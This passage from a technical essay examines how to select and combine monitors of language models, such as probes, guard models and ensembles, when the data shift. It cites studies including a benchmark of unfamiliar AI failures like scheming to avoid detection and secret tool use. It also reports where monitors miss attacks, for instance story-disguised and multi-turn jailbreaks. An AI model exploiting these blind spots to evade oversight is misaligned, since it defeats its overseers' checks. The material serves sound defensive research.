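Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is what the concepts leave unexplained. Madsen and colleagues describe this as constraining the Rashomon set during training. Two training runs would still produce different weights, but both models would have the same named concepts and calculate their contributions the same way. The paper's interpretability measures assess things like how well the concepts match their labels, not how much retrained models differ, so they don't test the argument that this approach helps with ties.

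The proposal concerns language models, but a developer could apply it to monitors by training them on the concepts' values instead of raw activations. Differences between tied monitors would then be easier to see, since one might give most weight to denials and another to medical leave. The ties would remain, because a probe with 33,000 inputs and 1,000 training examples has 33 weights per example. The developer would also still have to choose which concepts to allow, much as GPT-5-mini chose which components to keep.

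Limiting the inputs narrows the set of tied probes much further. With 19 components and 231 examples, Yoo and Skapars had about 12 examples for each weight. But a probe using the 19 components with the greatest variation had just as few weights and transferred worse, so narrowing the set helps only if it still contains a good probe.

A fixed library may also lack the concept a monitor needs. Madsen and colleagues' concepts mostly describe the topics of passages in the training documents, and an agent's misleading report can have the same topic as an honest one. Steerling-8B has a second channel of unnamed concepts for information the library doesn't cover, but a monitor that used them would be as hard to interpret as before. Named concepts can also have incomplete labels. In an example from the paper, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. Its calculated contribution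 to the output would be correct, but a developer who trusted the label would miss the gender information.

The constraint may also make the model somewhat less capable, though the evidence is hard to interpret. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks before instruction training, while six other models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, but all six were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. A developer who has to monitor an existing model would need to retrain it to use the method.

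## Should one monitor be chosen, or several combined?

After stress tests and inspection, a developer may still have several candidates, each better than the others on some kind of data. Suppose monitors X, Y and Z tie on the validation set. With thresholds that flag 1% of harmless cases, they have this recall on three kinds of shifted data:

| | First shift | Second shift | Third shift | Mean | Lowest | Largest regret |
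|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Z | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Regret is the gap between a monitor's recall and the best recall any candidate achieves on the same shift. On the third shift, Y has the best recall, 0.55, so X's regret is 0.25. X has the highest mean recall, Y has the highest worst-case recall, and Z has the smallest maximum regret.

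### What each rule assumes about deployment

Choosing by the mean makes sense if the developer expects equal numbers of failures from the three shifts and thinks every missed failure does the same harm. A developer with better estimates can weight the shifts accordingly. If the first two shifts are equally common, X has the highest weighted mean when the third accounts for less than about 55% of failures, and Y has the highest when it accounts for more. A rough estimate of the third shift's share may therefore be enough to choose a monitor.

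Choosing by the worst case suits a developer who expects attackers, because an attacker can look for the shift that a monitor handles worst and use only that one. With ordinary users the rule can be wasteful, because it would mean choosing Y over a monitor with recall of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.54.

Minimising the largest regret suits a developer who can't estimate how common the shifts will be and wants to avoid a choice that turns out much worse than an available alternative. Oddly, the answer depends on candidates nobody would deploy. If the developer removes Y, the best recall on the third shift falls to 0.40. X's largest regret is then 0.10 and Z's is still 0.20, so the choice switches from Z to X. The developer should settle the list of candidates before calculating any regrets.

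These rules also conflict on real probes. The table shows the share of attacks missed by two of the probes that Kramár and colleagues could not distinguish by overall error.

| Attack | Rolling-means probe | AlphaEvolve probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Long | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Spread over several turns | 26.3% | 32.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Disguised as part of a story | 42.5% | 27.6% |
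| Mean | 16.5% | 17.1% |

The rolling-means probe has a slightly better mean, but the AlphaEvolve probe has the better worst case and the smaller maximum regret. The stories would not be hard for attackers to produce, since Kramár and colleagues generated them with Gemini 2.5 Pro using a simple one-step method that worked about as well as a much more elaborate one. That favours the AlphaEvolve probe for a misuse monitor, at least if the two probes raise similar numbers of false alarms.

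### When does combining help?

The developer can use more than one monitor. Sending each case to X with probability 6/11, and otherwise to Y, would give an expected recall of 0.76, 0.76 and 0.41. The largest regret would be 0.14, lower than Z's. Running both monitors on every case could do better still, depending on how much their errors overlap.

Suppose three monitors each miss 40% of failures and flag 1% of harmless cases. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how many monitors must flag a case before the software acts:

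| Rule | Failures missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 40% | 1% |
| Any of the three flags | 6.4% | 2.97% |
| At least two flag | 35.2% | 0.03% |
| All three flag | 78.4% | 0.0001% |

The 6.4% is 0.4³, the chance that all three monitors miss the same failure if their misses are independent. If they always miss the same failures, the group misses 40%, the same as one monitor.

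A fair comparison also has to hold the false-alarm rate equal. To keep the "any" rule's rate at about 1%, the developer would need to raise each monitor's threshold until it flagged only 0.33% of harmless cases. If that cut each monitor's recall from 60% to 45% and their misses were independent, the group would miss 0.55³, or 16.6%, of failures. If the monitors instead missed the same failures but raised false alarms on different harmless cases, the group would miss 55%, compared with 40% for one monitor at its original threshold.

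Monitors are unlikely to miss failures independently, because some failures are harder for every monitor to catch. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of the easier half of failures and 70% of the harder half, or 40% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each half, all three miss (0.001 + 0.343)/2, or 17.2%, of failures, compared with 6.4% if their errors were independent across all failures.

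For two monitors that each miss a share m of failures, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.4, this is 16% at a correlation of 0, 28% at 0.5 and 37.6% at 0.9. A developer can measure the overlap directly by counting joint misses on a stress test, and should do so separately for each shift.

Averaging scores can also fail when most of the monitors use the same shortcut. Suppose a developer averages the verdicts of nine header detectors and one document checker, and flags an answer if the average exceeds 0.5. In a deployment without headers, the average never exceeds 0.1, so the group catches none of the hallucinated answers, although the document checker alone would have caught 90% of them.

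### Why retrained copies make the same mistakes

One way to get several monitors is to train the same design several times. Researchers have studied this most closely for reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed similarly in-distribution. The models disagreed more on unfamiliar data, especially if their underlying language models had different pretraining seeds. Those with the same pretraining seed tended to overrate the same answers, so fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model did not produce enough diversity to prevent these shared errors.

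Most developers can't afford to pretrain several language models, so they vary the later training steps. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), each member of the ensemble started as a copy of one pretrained model with a new random final layer. For each member, every training example had an equal chance of counting double or not at all. Attaching several small networks, called heads, to one shared model takes less compute. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a penalty that keeps each head's weights near their random starting values, which preserves some of the variety among the heads.

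*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a finding by Gleave and Irving that an ensemble of linear heads on one model gives a poor indication of where the model is wrong. Probes that share a language model have the same limitation, though probes on different layers may differ more than probes on the same layer.

### Training monitors to disagree

Instead of hoping that retraining produces variety, a developer can train for it. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method called DivDis that needs labelled training data and a collection of unlabelled examples from the new setting. One network has several heads. Every head must fit the training labels, but the heads must also make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled examples. The method measures dependence by mutual information:

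MI = D_KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂) )

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two heads' predictions, and D_KL measures how far their joint distribution is from what independence would give. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could reverse the other's predictions while using the same feature. If each head flags half the examples, their mutual information is 1 bit when they always agree or always disagree, and zero when they agree on exactly half. Another term discourages a head from giving every unlabelled example the same label.

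The developer then labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, with training data in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each method did worst. Two DivDis heads, with 16 labels to choose between them, reached 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose its better member raised that only to 36.0%. Labels help much less if none of the candidates uses the right feature.

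Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after another. The first model trains normally. The second fits the same labels, plus a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled examples:

penalty = −log[ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

where p₁(1) is the probability the first model gives to label 1, and so on. If both models are 90% sure of the same label, the penalty is 1.71. If they are 90% sure of opposite labels, it is 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that in a simple case with two equally predictive features, where the first model uses only one, the second will use only the other. The proof requires unlabelled examples in which the two features appear in new combinations.

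On tissue images from a new hospital, the better of two models trained this way was 93.1% accurate, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training. When the unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images, its accuracy was 88.8%. Averaging the two models gave 91.9% and 85.9%, so selecting the better one was more accurate in both cases. On photographs of household objects, the method's gain was within the margin of error.

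An earlier method by Teney and colleagues (2021) penalises models whose predictions respond to the same features in the same way. For linear probes, this means making the weights perpendicular. But two perpendicular probes can still always agree if each reads a different copy of the same fact, as in Jiang's example. In Lee and colleagues' implementation, the method reached only 33.4% on the birds.

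Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if the unlabelled examples are easy to tell from the training data, the second model can learn to base its verdict on which set an example comes from. This problem is worse for monitors when failures are rare. Suppose the first monitor is a header detector and the unlabelled data are ordinary chat without headers. The first monitor passes every answer, so the penalty pushes a second monitor to flag every answer, even though 98% of them are supported. The developer would do better to collect prompts with and without headers and a higher share of hallucinations.

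### Do these methods work on language models?

Most tests of both methods used images, but Lee, Yao and Finn included one language task, on the relation between two sentences. They reported that earlier methods trailed DivDis by up to 35 points across that task and two image tasks.

A related method has had larger tests on reward models. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, put 100 heads on a language model with two billion parameters, which made it only 0.03% larger. They then used a few labelled examples from a new user or task to set the weight of each head k:

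w_k ∝ exp(−L_k)

where L_k is the head's total loss on those examples. With only five labelled comparisons for each kind of task, the weighted ensemble outperformed the best existing reward models of its size on a standard benchmark. The plain average often did worse than the best single head, particularly on data far from the training data.

The weights depend heavily on the examples used to set them. Suppose a developer labels five hallucinated answers without headers, and the document checker gets all five right while the header detector gets all five wrong. With one unit of loss per error, the document checker receives 99.3% of the weight. Suppose the developer instead labels five random answers from deployment. All five are probably supported, and the header detector passes them all. If the document checker wrongly flags one, the header detector receives 73% of the weight.

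Reweighting also can't supply a skill that none of the heads has. When the target was harmlessness, it raised the ensemble's accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning a model on harmlessness data reached 73.3%. Reweighting was also less effective when the inputs themselves changed severely. It is a simple way to use a few labels, but it was tested on people's differing preferences, which are easier to adapt to than a new type of deception.

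### A benchmark of unfamiliar failures

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compares single and combined monitors on failures missing from the monitors' safety training. Existing guard models have already seen so many kinds of failure that new ones are hard to find, so the researchers trained their own guards on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They called the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

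Four of the seven kinds involve unfamiliar prompts: jailbreaks, false reports about missing or failed tools, secret tool use, and insecure code. The other three involve familiar prompts but unfamiliar replies, in which the model schemes to avoid detection, flatters the user to an extreme degree, or tries to control what the user does.

They tried adding two detectors of unfamiliar inputs to a guard. One measures perplexity, using a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations, so text unlike those conversations gets a high score. The other measures how far the guard's internal activations z are from those for safe training conversations, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

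d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to departures in directions where the training activations varied little. It closely resembles the quantity that determines how far tied linear probes could diverge on a new input. A large distance can therefore be a sign that some tied probes would disagree, even if all the ones the developer trained agree.

The table shows results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The five-guard ensemble uses the highest of its members' scores.

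| Share flagged | One guard | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + distance | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
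| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Mean of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Harmless Swahili text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

All five monitors tie on familiar failures at a tolerance of one percentage point, but their mean recall on unfamiliar failures ranges from 29.5% to 39.2%. Feng and colleagues report higher averages, from 37.1% to 45.7%, because theirs include the familiar failures.

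The five guards did worse than one because their scores were highly correlated, so the extra guards added too little to make up for a higher threshold. The threshold had to rise to keep false alarms at 1%, because taking the highest of five scores also raises the scores of harmless conversations. But with Qwen2.5 7B, the ensemble did slightly better than one guard, averaging 25.8% on the unfamiliar kinds, compared with 24.0%. The evidence shows that this kind of ensemble adds little, though it doesn't always do harm.

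### A rule for breaking the tie

To combine a guard with a detector of unfamiliar inputs, Feng and colleagues add their scores:

S = S_guard + λ × S_unfamiliar

The rule is to choose the largest weight λ that doesn't lower recall on familiar failures at a 1% false positive rate, so the tie in the table is partly deliberate. This gives the combination that responds most strongly to unfamiliar inputs among those that do at least as well as the guard on familiar failures. The rule needs no examples of the new failures.

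For example, suppose λ is 0.05 and the threshold is 1. A conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 0 and passes. One with the same guard score and a distance of 100 gets a total of 2, so the monitor flags it.

The rule rests on the belief that new failures will look unfamiliar, and that catching them is worth false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text. Those false alarms can be very frequent. The distance detector flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. If 1% of a million harmless conversations were in Swahili, the monitor would flag about 9,840 of those 10,000 and about 9,900 of the other 990,000.

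Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% and left recall on the failures unchanged. This is an easy repair for a developer who notices the problem, but every new language or layout may need its own. MOOD also has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it can't be used to test whether the repair makes those easier to miss. The perplexity detector is a compromise with a smaller drawback. It provides at least half the gain in jailbreak recall, and its false alarm rate on Swahili is 10.9%.

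The gains also depend on the underlying model. Adding both detectors raised mean recall on the unfamiliar kinds by 7.9 points for Gemma 2 9B but by only 0.4 for the 27B version. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard with both detectors averaged 29.9%, slightly more than the 28.5% of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard alone. Every combination in the table caught less than 10% of the tool-related failures and less than 10% of the insecure code. Perplexity did especially badly on tools, because averaging over a long conversation dilutes the few unusual tokens.

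Feng and colleagues also compared several specialised guards with one guard trained on more kinds of failure. For each test set, they trained six guards, each with one of the other six failure types added to its training data, and counted a failure as caught if any guard flagged it. They then trained one guard on all six types. With Gemma 2 9B, the single guard caught 51.8% of failures on average and the six guards caught 47.0%, even though the six, each with its own 1% threshold, could together flag up to 6% of harmless conversations. A developer with examples of several failures should therefore try pooling them in one monitor before running a monitor for each. Pooling did not help with every failure, though, as the single guard caught much more of the scheming (82% against 58%) but fewer of the jailbreaks (61% against 69%).

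### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that the usual detectors of unfamiliar inputs have a flaw that no adjustment can fix. Distance detectors measure whether an input produces unusual activations, and uncertainty detectors measure whether a classifier is unsure which known label to give. Neither measures whether the input came from a new source.

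A classifier learns the features that separate its own classes and may ignore others. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance between activations to detect photographs of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, near chance, because training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. In a language test, they trained a model to judge the relation between two sentences and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar examples. The same threshold accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets.

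Modelling the probability of the text, as a perplexity detector does, has a different flaw. Suppose inputs from the familiar source follow a normal distribution centred on 0, inputs from a new source follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally improbable under the familiar distribution, so the detector treats them alike. But if both sources are equally common, a value of 2 is about seven times as likely to come from the new source as from the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the familiar one. The detector can't tell the two values apart without information about the new source.

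Li and colleagues also object to ensembles, because uncertainty about the weights shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as common. In their experiment on the last layer of an image classifier, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew. This argument is strongest if the data eventually determine the weights. With underspecification, some combinations of weights may stay undetermined however much familiar data the developer adds, so disagreement between models that differ in those combinations could remain useful. Li and colleagues also found that adding a distance score to an uncertainty score helped in some cases but was not reliably better than using either alone.

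MOOD supports part of the objection. Swahili is unfamiliar but harmless, while extreme flattery produced activations close to those of familiar conversations. But a monitor only has to catch failures, which it can do without identifying every new source. Adding the distance score raised average recall for all six language models that Feng and colleagues tried. The detectors give a guard useful extra evidence, but a low distance does not prove that a conversation is safe.

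### Falling back on another score

Instead of treating unfamiliar inputs as suspicious, a developer can rely less on the trained monitor when they appear. Stacey and colleagues do this in their hybrid back-off method, which combines a probe with the token-probability score. They rank a new answer's Mahalanobis distance among those of the N training examples and divide the rank by N + 1 to get R. The weight on token probability is

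w = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and w = 1 otherwise

and the probe gets the remaining 1 − w. An answer closer than three-quarters of the training examples has R = 0.25, so token probability gets 75% of the weight. Once an answer is further away than half the training examples, the method ignores the probe.

On short answers from Llama, the hybrid had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.66 in-distribution, slightly above the probe's 0.63. It scored 0.61 in the leave-one-out test and 0.57 in the three harder settings, where it matched token probability because it had stopped using the probe. It still avoided the probe's sharp drop on unfamiliar data.

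The method depends on a good fallback score. In Gemma's leave-one-out test, the hybrid scored 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 of token probability alone. On long answers, where token probability is no better than chance, using the hybrid instead of the probe lowered the in-distribution score from 0.32 to 0.20 on Llama and from 0.32 to 0.03 on Gemma. The hybrid converts both scores to ranks across the whole test set, so a system that judges answers one at a time would need a stored sample for comparison.

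### Deferring to a larger model

A prompted language model can serve as the fallback if the developer can afford to run it on some cases. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. Their system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash for the final decision.

This cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Deferring 8% of prompts reduced the error below that of either the probe or Flash alone. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain. The researchers plotted the results by varying the thresholds on the test data, though they don't think this matters much with only one quantity to vary.

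The two monitors make different mistakes, which helps explain why combining them works. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, and Flash flagged 14.1%. The probe missed 42.5% of attacks disguised as stories, and Flash missed 20.7%. Deferring more prompts to Flash than the best setting did increased the error, because Flash then overruled the probe where the probe was more reliable. A larger model can also be weak on particular kinds of attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper version, missed 55% of long attacks when it judged every prompt itself.

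Deferring to a larger model helps only if the probe is uncertain about its mistakes. Suppose that out of 100 attacks, a probe flags 60, defers 15 and confidently passes 25. If the larger model catches 12 of the 15, recall rises from 60% to 72%, and even a perfect model could raise it only to 75%. A distribution shift may increase the number of attacks the probe confidently passes without increasing the number it defers, since a probe can give a very low score to an attack unlike any in its training data. To find such attacks, the developer would also have to send the larger model a random sample of the prompts that the probe passed.
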